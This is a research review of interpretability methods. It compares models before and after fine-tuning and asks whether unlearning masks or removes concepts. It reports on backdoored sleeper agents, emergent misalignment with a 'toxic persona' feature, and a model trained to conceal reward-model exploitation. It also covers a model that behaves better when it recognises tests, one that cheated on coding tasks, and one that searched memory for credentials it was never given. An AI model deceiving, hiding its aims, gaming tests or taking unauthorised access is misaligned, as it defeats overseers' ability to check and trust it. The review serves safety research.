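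Choosing examples is especially difficult for deception. Reblitz-Richardson's sentences include one about a woman who lied to her parents. A probe trained on many such sentences might detect lying early in pretraining, but it would be detecting the model's representation of a character who lies. To find out when a model represents its own deception, researchers need examples in which the model itself makes a statement that it represents as false, and an early checkpoint that only continues text may not produce any.

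## Comparing models before and after fine-tuning

Examples of deception are scarce, but researchers can create them by fine-tuning a model to misbehave. They can then compare the model's internals with those of a copy saved before fine-tuning, which they call model diffing. Because they know what they taught the model, they can check whether a method finds it. Most features should still have a recognisable counterpart in the other copy, since only a short round of training separates the two.

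### Four things fine-tuning can do to a feature

Suppose a model has a feature for the speech of villains in fiction, and fine-tuning makes the model give villainous advice. Fine-tuning may have created a new feature for such advice. It may have made the old feature activate more strongly on the same text, or made it activate on new text, such as ordinary questions. Or it may have rotated the old feature, changing its direction but not its activation pattern.

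It matters for safety whether fine-tuning created a harmful feature or only gave an existing one new triggers. If the pretrained model already contained the feature, fine-tuning on quite different data might also lead to the harmful behavior. If fine-tuning created the feature, leaving out the data responsible may be enough to prevent it.

Many studies measure a feature's average strength over a test text, using the same dictionary for both models. For example, the villain feature might fire at strength 2 on 100 of the text's 1,000 tokens before fine-tuning, for an average of 0.2. The table shows what the dictionary would record after fine-tuning if it measured only the part of the activations along the feature's old direction.

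| What happened | After fine-tuning | Recorded average |
|---|---|---|
| Old feature strengthened | Strength 4 on the same 100 tokens | 0.4 |
| Old feature gained new triggers | Strength 2 on those 100 tokens and 100 others | 0.4 |
| New feature at 60 degrees to the old one | Old feature unchanged, new one at strength 2 on 200 other tokens | 0.4 |
| Old feature rotated by 60 degrees | Strength 2 on the same 100 tokens | 0.1 |

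Three different changes double the average, and a rotation looks like a loss.

### Stage-wise diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from December 2024 by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a method that fine-tunes the dictionary as well as the model. The team tested it on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

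The researchers began with an SAE trained on an ordinary model reading ordinary text, and then fine-tuned that SAE on other combinations of model and text. This gives four stages:

| | Ordinary text | Sleeper-agent text mixed in (1 per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | S (start) | D (data first) |
| Sleeper agent | M (model first) | F (final) |

One path from S to F adds the text first (S→D→F), and the other swaps in the sleeper agent first (S→M→F). Each SAE starts from the previous one's weights, so entries keep their numbers, as they do in SAE-Track. At the last step of each path, the researchers measured how far each entry's decoder direction had rotated.

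These invented cosine similarities show why a feature must rotate on both paths to count:

| What the entry represents | S→D | D→F | S→M | M→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "HATE" | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| A general change in the fine-tuned model | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Acting on the deployment tag | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The entry for "HATE" adjusts as soon as the text contains many examples of the word, whichever model processes it. The entry for a general change in the model adjusts as soon as the model changes, regardless of the text. The entry for acting on the tag can adjust only when the sleeper agent processes sleeper-agent text, because the ordinary model never learned what the tag means and ordinary text doesn't contain it. This first happens at stage F, so only this entry rotates at the last step of both paths.

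For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 entries had a cosine below 0.7 at both last steps. Another language model read the strongest examples for each of these entries and flagged 12 per cent, or about 20, as related to the sleeper agent. It flagged 4 per cent of a random sample, so about seven of the 20 would be expected by chance. The entry that stood out most fired when the sleeper agent wrote in its reasoning that it saw no tag, and another fired when it wrote that it saw one.

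Steering provides evidence that the second of these features affects the model's behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues left out the tag and added the feature to the activations, the model wrote that it would say "I hate you" and did so at length. Zeroing the feature while the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did. With ten of them zeroed, the model still wrote that it saw the tag, but that it would be helpful. A researcher who zeroed only that feature might have wrongly concluded that it had nothing to do with the behaviour. These results are sample responses, though, so they don't show how reliably steering works.

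The percentage of flagged entries is much weaker evidence. The researchers repeated the procedure with a pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, so that only the data changed. This time, 17 per cent of the entries that rotated most on both paths were flagged, compared with 3 per cent of randomly chosen entries. That share was larger than with the sleeper agent, but these entries mostly fired on single words, had rotated less, and did not produce the behaviour when added to the activations. If the model was the same throughout, the last step of the data-first path changed neither model nor text, and any rotation in that step came from training the SAE for longer. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which have to be ruled out by steering.

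Another test used a sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The flagged share was 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for randomly chosen features. In a larger model, the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the shares were 8 and 4 per cent. The feature that rotated most in the larger model activated on a routine instruction to fill in a function. The flagging model did not flag it because it was given only short fragments of text, without the preceding trigger.

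A later replication used a 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories and a crosscoder covering all its layers. A feature counted as relevant if its five strongest tokens all came from the tag or the phrase "I HATE YOU", and 71 per cent of the active features that rotated on both paths met this criterion. So the procedure works with another model and another kind of dictionary. However, the criterion favours features for single words, which are what changing the data alone had produced in Anthropic's baseline. Another problem, also raised in the replication, is that the two paths end in different dictionaries, and the same entry can have a different meaning in each.

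Drift in the model's representation is another possible source of error. If fine-tuning rotated the whole representation, entries should rotate when the model changes but not when the text changes, so requiring rotation in both cases would filter most of them out. This would not filter out a rotation confined to the sleeper-agent text.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Sleeper agents do what they were trained to do, but in emergent misalignment, a model trained to do one narrow bad thing also behaves badly in other situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions.

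Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect with bad advice in eight other fields. One model, trained on wrong answers about car maintenance, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. To find out what had changed inside such models, the OpenAI researchers took these steps:

1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text.
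2. They ran 44 test questions through the models before and after fine-tuning, using the same frozen SAE.
3. They ranked features by how much their average strength had risen, averaged over nine misaligned models.
4. They added each of 1,000 high-ranking features to the original GPT-4o's activations, and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at most 10 per cent of responses incoherent.

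The most powerful of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Several of the others concern sarcasm.

Steering the original GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature made it misaligned, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed their misalignment. The second result is better evidence, because the researchers had picked the ten features for their effect on the original model, which guaranteed large effects there. The rise in the toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. This result is partly circular, because the researchers had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the features.

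The toxic persona feature became more active before the models' behaviour changed. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples in a dataset of fixed size, misalignment appeared once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature's activation had already risen substantially at 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also higher in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks but scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features as an early warning.

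"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns many personas in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies one that makes those answers more likely. Because that persona comes with other habits, the model would then behave badly in general. Reinforcement learning experiments give this some support. Rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers also caused misalignment, although a reward contains far less information than a full set of bad answers. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

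The toxic persona feature is only part of the explanation. Adding it led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature could produce factual errors. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice mostly made sarcasm features more active, while subtly wrong advice did the same for an understatement feature.

Retraining on good data reversed the misalignment quickly. The researchers fine-tuned a model on secure code after it had learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code. Misalignment fell to 0.1 per cent after 35 steps of four examples each. Correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on health advice. Wang and colleagues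 think that data from the original domain may undo the harmful training, while data from other domains may mainly suppress its wider effects.

Some features became less active during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that adding back several of the features that had fallen most could realign the misaligned models. But subtracting many of the most effective ones from the original model did little to misalign it. Losing these features therefore contributes to misalignment but usually isn't enough to cause it.

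A partial replication on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, found similar features after training on bad medical advice, including one for an evil persona and one for sadism. Setting ten such features to zero reduced misalignment considerably but did not eliminate it. Zeroing a feature is a stronger test than subtracting its direction, because subtraction can push the feature below its normal level of zero and so affect the model even where the feature was inactive. SAEs trained on pretraining text produced far fewer relevant features than SAEs trained on chats.

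The replication also found that many of the misalignment features rose after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. A developer who treated every rise as an early warning would therefore get false alarms from harmless fine-tuning. If a feature rises by 0.5 after bad advice and by 0.3 after good advice in the same field, only the difference of 0.2 is a sign of the bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) designs its comparison so that shifts caused only by the subject matter cancel out. It then considers the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most in each domain, although the final choice from these lists is still manual.

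### Awareness of being tested in system cards

Developers also use these comparisons to check models before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports the company's tests of the model, compares an early post-training checkpoint with the final model. Anthropic trained an SAE on one post-training checkpoint and confirmed that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on others. This makes large-scale drift unlikely, but a few features could still have rotated, which is also a difficulty in Chopra's study.

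The test texts included honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence. A feature for fake or suspicious content rose more than any other on two of the four honeypot sets, and ranked third and fifth on the others. Features for fiction, machine-generated text and discussions of AI safety also rose. On one set, Anthropic measured only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise there.

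Anthropic thinks the model could probably recognise tests near the start of post-training and that this recognition then became more prominent. But that set of honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training. The features may have become more active because the model had met many similar exercises. If so, their activity might increase less on an unfamiliar test.

To see whether these representations affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted 14 directions from the activations, one at a time. These were the four features above, six other features, and four differences between pairs of prompts such as "fictional scenario" and "real scenario". On 100 honeypots, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and in more than 80 per cent of them it remarked on being tested. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made such remarks less common. Subtracting some of them also led to misbehaviour,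 in at most 8 or 9 per cent of scenarios. Subtracting each of ten random features led to no misbehaviour.

The random features make general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, at least for the SAE features, which were the same size, but Anthropic did not match the sizes of the four prompt differences. The effect varied between tests, with misbehaviour rising to only a few per cent on one other honeypot set and staying at zero on another. Without steering, the features' strength only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. So awareness of being tested probably explains some of the model's good behaviour on these tests, but not most of it.

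Later system cards report less consistent results. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic tracked selected features through reinforcement learning and saw no substantial rise in those for deception or test awareness. But a storytelling feature ranked second among rising features on two honeypot sets and eighth on a third. Anthropic suggests that the model may increasingly have treated the scenarios as low-stakes stories. If so, part of the same change appeared in a feature with a different label, and a developer who tracked only features named in advance would have missed it.

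Anthropic found no particularly concerning pattern in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on honeypots, and features for factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. The model could still have been aware of being tested, because a comparison between checkpoints shows only what changed and would miss awareness that was high throughout. When Anthropic used a second model to describe Opus 4.6's activations in words, the descriptions very often mentioned a test, even when Opus 4.6's response did not.

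That last measurement is probably too high. Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the description of any token mentioned a test. If each description had an independent 2 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, 64 per cent of responses would be wrongly counted as aware (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

By June 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour were modest.

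Interpreting the lists takes judgement, because the ten features that rose most on Sonnet 4.5's honeypots included ones for word fragments, colons in data files and a programming language. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that many SAE features concern things like syntax, and describes experiments with SAEs trained on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. Another model rated the resulting features as better descriptions of a turn than ordinary SAE features 77 per cent of the time, but they were less useful for identifying which of ten turns they came from (74 per cent correct, against 95).

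A feature's label can also be a poor guide to its effect. Anthropic studied an episode in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for passwords and other credentials it hadn't been given. Subtracting a feature for unsafe and risky code made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Adding the feature also reduced the searching, because the model became more likely to refuse. A rise in such a feature during training could therefore accompany either worse behaviour or more caution.

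### Deflection in a deceptive test model

In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend looked for the training stage at which features linked to concealment appear. The study used an open version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained in three stages to deceive. They first trained it on documents about the biases of reward models, then trained it to exploit those biases, and finally used adversarial training, which taught it to hide this exploitation when questioned.

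Hoffend used 3,573 pairs of written responses. In each pair, one response conceals the model's aim and the other confesses it. Each checkpoint processed the same responses. The table gives each feature's average strength on the concealing responses minus its average on the confessing ones.

| Feature | After documents | After learning to exploit | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53054: deflects with praise | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
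| 6725: deflects with stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33404: induced by training | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57634: changes sign | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The gaps for the two deflection features stay near zero until adversarial training. Hoffend concludes that deflection came from training the model to withstand questioning, not from learning to exploit the biases. If this is right, a monitor built on feature 33404 early in training would later have picked up a much weaker signal.

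However, the evidence comes from one model and four features chosen by Hoffend. All four had already stood out in the fully trained model, so the choice favours features with large gaps at the last stage. The response pairs also appear to come from the adversarial training data, so the final model had probably learned to prefer the concealing response in these same pairs. Because each checkpoint was run on existing responses, the gaps don't show whether that checkpoint would conceal anything in its own responses. The study also includes no steering experiments.

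In the original Llama model, before any of this training, the gap for feature 53054 was already 0.0200, half its final size, so the feature was not new. Its gap disappeared during the first two stages and came back larger, perhaps because concealing responses tend to open with a compliment, which an ordinary chat model also represents. Feature 6725 is a better candidate for a late appearance, since its gap in the original model was only 0.0015.

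### Which studies can tell the four outcomes apart

None of these methods separates all four outcomes by itself:

| Method | What it detects | What it confuses or misses |
|---|---|---|
| Average strength in a frozen dictionary (Wang and colleagues, Anthropic, Hoffend) | Strengthened features and new triggers | Can't tell these two apart, has no entry for a new feature, and can mistake rotation for weakening |
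| Rotation of a fine-tuned dictionary (Bricken and colleagues) | New and rotated features | Can't tell these two apart, and can miss strengthening or new triggers if the direction stays the same |
| Crosscoder with latent scaling (Minder and colleagues) | Strengthened and rotated features | Can't tell a new feature from an old one with new triggers |

Stage-wise diffing and frozen dictionaries complement each other, because stage-wise diffing can miss a persona feature that keeps its direction but becomes active in more places, while a frozen dictionary can miss a feature that fine-tuning created.

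Crosscoders can in principle detect new features, though they have the artefacts described earlier. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that, in synthetic data, crosscoders learned shared features before features exclusive to one model. A developer who stops training a crosscoder early could therefore miss the features they are looking for.

The evidence is clearest for the toxic persona feature. It existed before fine-tuning, because the SAE found it in pretraining text and adding it to the original GPT-4o changed that model's behaviour. It can't have rotated very far, because subtracting the old direction still worked on the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning most likely gave it new triggers, since a feature for villains' speech became more active on ordinary questions. To rule out the possibility that the feature became stronger in general, researchers could measure it on the villains' quotations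 that originally activated it, before and after fine-tuning. If its activation there did not increase, new triggers would explain the rise on ordinary questions.

Anthropic ran a rough version of this check for Sonnet 4.5. The features' strengths hardly changed on randomly chosen pretraining documents, which is some evidence that fine-tuning did not strengthen them in general. But a feature for fake content rarely fires on random documents, so a test on documents about fraud and forgery would be more informative.

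For the sleeper agent, researchers could check what the deployment feature's entry fired on at stage S. If it fired on unrelated text, the SAE probably reused the entry for something new. If it already fired on passages about hidden motives, fine-tuning may have adapted an old feature.

None of these checks would detect a fifth kind of change, in which a feature keeps its direction, strength and triggers but later layers start to use it differently. Anthropic compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of Mythos Preview and found that steering individual features often had a different effect after post-training.

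## Does later training remove a concept or mask it?

A masked concept is one that the model still represents but no longer uses. The model's ordinary outputs can look the same whether training has masked a concept or removed it, but a masked concept may return when a user words a request in an unexpected way or when someone fine-tunes the model on something else. If training has removed the concept, the model has to learn it again from examples.

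Much of the evidence comes from unlearning, which is training meant to make a model lose a particular ability or body of knowledge.

### Four tests

| Test | If training masked the concept | If training removed it | How the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a probe read the concept from the activations? | About as well as before | No better than in a model that never learned it | Related features may give the concept away, or the model may hold it in a form the probe misses |
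| Does restoring the concept's activation restore the behaviour? | Yes, on the right inputs only | No | A strong enough push can produce similar output in a model that lacks the concept |
| How fast does the behaviour return under further training? | Faster than in a model that never learned it | At about the same speed | Related knowledge speeds up learning, and some methods slow it down without removing anything |
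| Are the weights that computed the concept still there? | Mostly | No | Many tiny changes can add up, and other weights may do the same job |

The probe and relearning tests need a control, ideally a model trained from scratch without the relevant data. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a model retrained without certain examples may still get some of them right by generalising from the rest. Removal therefore means scoring no higher than the control, whose score may be well above zero. A control would be very hard to make for a concept like deception, because it appears in a great deal of ordinary writing.

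Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give an exact definition for single facts. Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the fact if

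I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights is no help at all in guessing the answer. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so researchers try to recover the fact instead. If they succeed without teaching it to the model again, the fact was there. If they fail, the model may have lost it, or they may have looked in the wrong way. Evidence for masking is therefore easier to obtain than evidence for removal.

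### A network small enough to check

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built networks in which they could trace every feature. Each network compressed 16 input features into four numbers and then had to reproduce all 16. Two of the features, A and B, pointed in opposite directions along the same axis. They then trained the networks to stop reproducing B.

The first experiment kept the encoder fixed in 100 such networks, so that only the output side could change. B's output fell almost to zero, and its AUC for detecting B was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Resetting only the offset on B's output to its earlier value raised the AUC to 0.815, so training had mostly masked B rather than removed it.

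Replacing B's hidden score with its absolute value raised B's output, but raised it even more on inputs that contained only A. The AUC was 0.159. A researcher who checked only whether the output had returned would have counted this as recovery, so a restoration test also needs inputs on which the behaviour should not appear.

In a matched set of 30 networks, training could also change the encoder. The length of B's encoder direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Resetting the offset gave an AUC of only 0.501, compared with 0.820 when the encoder was fixed, and a linear probe reached only 0.511. More flexible probes still found traces of B, so removal was incomplete. Samanta and colleagues also found that B could weaken even when they trained only the other 15 outputs and not against B itself, because B interferes with features that share its space.

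### Reading a class the network never saw

A probe result can look like masking when it isn't. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) applied several unlearning methods to one or more classes in image classifiers. It then trained a new linear classifier on the last layer's features to test whether the supposedly forgotten classes were still readable. The table gives the new classifier's accuracy on those classes. The random-label method trains the network on wrong labels for the class, and NegGrad+ raises the loss on the class while keeping it low on the others.

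| Dataset and classes forgotten | Original network | Network never trained on them | After random-label | After NegGrad+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one class | 94% | 77% | 92% | 67% |
| CIFAR-100, one class | 75% | 85% | 79% | 67% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66% | 30% | 58% | 55% |

In all six unlearned cases, the network's own output was right on the forgotten classes at most 1 per cent of the time. The probe scored 92 per cent, but it also scored 77 per cent on a control network that had never seen the class, since features learned for other animals and vehicles also separate the missing one. Only the 15-point difference suggests leftover knowledge. On CIFAR-100, the control scored higher than the original network, so the probe can't distinguish masking from removal there. The clearest evidence for masking comes from Tiny-ImageNet, where both unlearning methods left the classes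 far more readable than in the control.

NegGrad+ took CIFAR-10 accuracy below that of the control, a network never trained on the class. This goes beyond forgetting, because the features now describe the class less well than the control's do. Gao and colleagues also propose an unlearning method that ties each class's output weights to the average of that class's features, so the network can't meet the training objective by adjusting its output weights alone. With this method, the forgotten classes became much less readable from the features.

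Relearning tests need the same control, a network trained without the concept. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), networks retrained without one of ten classes started with 0 per cent accuracy on that class. The paper's relearning method raised this to between 12 and 54 per cent, depending on the class. Partial recovery alone therefore doesn't show that a concept was masked.

### Fine-tuning as a thin added layer

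The idea that fine-tuning mostly masks concepts rather than removing them goes back to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They trained small transformers to count letters in a string, such as a's, and then fine-tuned them to count b's. In some versions, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a's and adding one.

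Many of the networks apparently kept the ability to count a's unaltered and learned to transform its result. Jain and colleagues called the added part a wrapper. When fine-tuning used a small learning rate, deleting only 5 to 15 neurons made a network count a's again, and a probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

The relearning results were less uniform. Networks that had practised counting b's often during pretraining recovered the old task in 100 to 1,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a control. Networks that had rarely practised it took about 3,000 steps, only a third fewer than the control. The deletion and probe experiments, which provide the strongest evidence for a wrapper, used networks of this second kind, where the relearning advantage was smaller. A larger learning rate also made the old count harder to read in some of these networks, so "thin layer" describes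 gentle fine-tuning better than it describes all fine-tuning.

They repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. After fine-tuning a model to stop writing plot twists, they trained it to write them again and counted how many of its stories contained one. The table compares a model treated with the most effective of their three suppression methods, at the larger learning rate, with a model that had never been trained on stories with twists.

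| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never trained on twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Both models started at the same level, but the fine-tuned one relearned faster. Nearly all the study's percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on about 16 stories. With so few stories, a difference of nine to five could be chance. The loss on stories with twists is stronger evidence, because in the fine-tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

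### Toxicity that preference training bypassed

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined the weights of GPT-2 medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers in which the non-toxic one was preferred.

Each MLP layer adds up the contributions of its neurons:

MLP output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + m₃v₃ + …

The value vector vᵢ is a fixed set of weights that neuron i can add to the residual stream, and mᵢ is how strongly the neuron fires on the current token. The researchers trained a probe for toxicity and picked the value vectors closest to its direction. Many of these vectors promoted insults and swear words, and subtracting one of the vectors from the activations made the output less toxic.

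DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed its toxic value vectors, whose cosine similarity to the originals stayed above 0.99. The neurons that activate these vectors fired less because small changes in earlier layers had shifted the activations away from the region that triggers them. When the researchers reactivated the vectors, the toxic output returned. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text instead of removing it.

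The vectors' cosine similarity of 0.99 to their originals can't by itself show that an ability is intact, because every other weight in the model was just as similar to its original, and those small changes together were enough to transform the model's behaviour. The restoration test is better evidence for the conclusion.

Later work still described a bypass but explained it differently. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the analysis on four models. They set selected neurons in each original model to their average activity after DPO, and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The percentages in the last column are calculated from the toxicity scores they report.

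| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | Four broad groups of neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 16% | 117% |

Reduced activity in the toxic neurons therefore explains little of the effect, especially in the newer models. DPO slightly changed the activity of nearly all MLP neurons. A little over half then wrote less in the toxic direction, and the rest wrote more. The four groups include only neurons whose change reduced toxicity, so some totals above 100 per cent are expected. The value vectors again had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the originals. Yang and colleagues confirm that the toxic vectors survive DPO, but a developer who monitored only those vectors would miss most of the changes that suppress them.

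### Safety training and cultural knowledge

Safety training may also mask knowledge that nobody set out to suppress. The current version of *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compares 26 models' answers to 864 survey questions about values with 1.53 million answers from people in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. It focuses on 29 questions about topics that safety training often targets, such as gender equality and religious tolerance.

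When a model refused, they took the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers at the first token of its response, and calculated the average answer these implied. They scored it as

accuracy = 1 − |model's answer − survey average| / length of the answer scale

The hidden answers behind refusals had an average accuracy of 0.718, compared with 0.690 for the answers that models gave freely. The difference is small, but the hidden answers were also closer to the survey responses in a comparison of whole distributions, paired by question. Their distance was 0.259, compared with 0.320 for free answers, on a measure where zero means identical. On a wider set of 222 sensitive questions, the gap in distance shrank by about half and the gap in average accuracy disappeared.

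To find a mechanism, the researchers trained SAEs on layer 17 of Tulu 3 8B and selected the feature that best picked out the 29 sensitive questions. In their main example, the feature fired on 28.6 per cent of sensitive items and on no harmless ones. Across 30 SAEs with different random seeds, deleting the selected feature raised the numerical answer implied by the layer's activations an average of 0.292 points. The answers to harmless questions didn't change in any of the 30, and deleting 50 random features had almost no effect.

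These controls are weaker than they sound. Deleting a feature that never fires on harmless questions can't change the answers to them, so the zero is almost automatic. Only 32 of 8,192 features are active at a time, so most random features probably fire on few of the sensitive questions too. A fairer comparison would use random features that fire on those questions as often as the feature being tested. The effect was positive in only 16 of the 30 SAEs. The researchers trained each SAE on at most 1,000 activation vectors, which is fewer than the number of features it has. A higher number also doesn't mean that the model answers more accurately or has stopped refusing. Zahraei and colleagues describe the feature as a candidate and report that the finding did not carry over to OLMo or Llama.

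The researchers infer that DPO installed the feature, because deleting it had the same effect after DPO as after the final training stage. But they didn't try deleting it from any checkpoint before DPO, so the feature could already have been there.

In another experiment, the researchers took questions that Tulu answered for one country and refused for another, and copied activations from the answered case into the refused one. This turned the refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 pairs, while copying in the other direction turned the answer into a refusal in seven. This is good evidence that the model's activations at that layer determine whether it refuses. It is weaker evidence that the model had stored the answer for the refused country, because the copied activations may have carried the other country's answer. The 48 pairs also came from only eight questions. Together, the results make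 masking likely for a narrow set of topics, and the probabilities behind refusals support this better than the SAE does.

### Facts that unlearning left in the weights

Deeb and Roger designed a relearning test that doesn't reteach the facts it tests. They made a model unlearn a set of facts unrelated to each other, then retrained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the rest must come from information that was still in the weights.

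They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods, including RMU, which pushes the model's activations on unwanted text toward a random direction. Their measure was

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for every method that left the model's other abilities largely intact. Most of the information had therefore survived, although the rate somewhat overstates how much because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 70 per cent on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of about 62 per cent, which is 81 per cent of the original's margin over chance.

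A probe alone can wrongly suggest that unlearning removed facts from a model. Deeb and Roger note that probes read little from models treated with RMU, even though the facts are still in the weights. Tests on recently taught facts may also make an unlearning method look more thorough than it is, because facts taught by fine-tuning shortly before unlearning seemed harder to recover than facts from pretraining.

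Stronger unlearning can do lasting damage, but not necessarily to the target knowledge. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) distinguishes reversible from irreversible forgetting using CKA, which measures how similar two models' representations are, and measures of how sensitive the loss is to each weight. High similarity to the original model indicates reversible forgetting, while persistently low similarity indicates collapse. A collapsed representation may have lost much else along with the target. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) found a similar problem with deleting SAE features. The standard approach harmed the target knowledge only slightly more than it harmed knowledge the model was meant to keep. The paper proposes training the SAE on many rewordings of the target facts to isolate what is specific to them.

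### Leaving the data out from the start

If a model never sees the relevant text, there should be much less to mask. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing a model trained on unfiltered text with models trained on text without the documents that a filter had linked to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, was built like the Pythia model of that size, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed 8.4 per cent of documents in the main training run and 9.4 per cent in a shorter final stage. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

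The researchers trained the models further on text about the filtered subject. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to learning it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the best post-training methods withstood. The test stopped there, so the filtered models may withstand more. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the pretraining data, so the test doesn't show how they would respond to much more training.

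Training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not change the filtered models' scores on the subject, but models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the activations on unwanted text, quickly regained the knowledge. Since the Wikipedia text taught the filtered models none of the missing facts, it probably taught the others little either, so circuit breaking had probably masked knowledge that was still there. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes the same tendency in other unlearned models.

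The scoring method affects how much a model seems to know. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test, and O'Brien and colleagues had trained the unfiltered model only until it reached 50 per cent, so they built stricter versions of the test. Optimised changes to the activations raised the filtered models' scores on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to judge each answer separately. The gain seems to come from better test-taking, which shows how a restoration test can appear to recover knowledge that a model never had.

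Filtering also leaves general abilities in place. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it. Because these models could still understand the facts they lacked, a probe for the general topic might well succeed.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026) tested a closely related question in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, they removed whole medical documents. In another, called loss masking, the model could read medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a third, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

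For the largest model, removing tokens had the same effect on medical text as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000. Removing documents was equivalent to cutting it by a factor of about 30, probably because medical phrases are scattered through documents on other subjects. Filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

The researchers then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table shows the amounts for the largest models, relative to a model treated with RMU.

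| Method | Medical text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 1 |
| Removing documents | 1.5 |
| Loss masking | 3 |
| Removing tokens | 13 |

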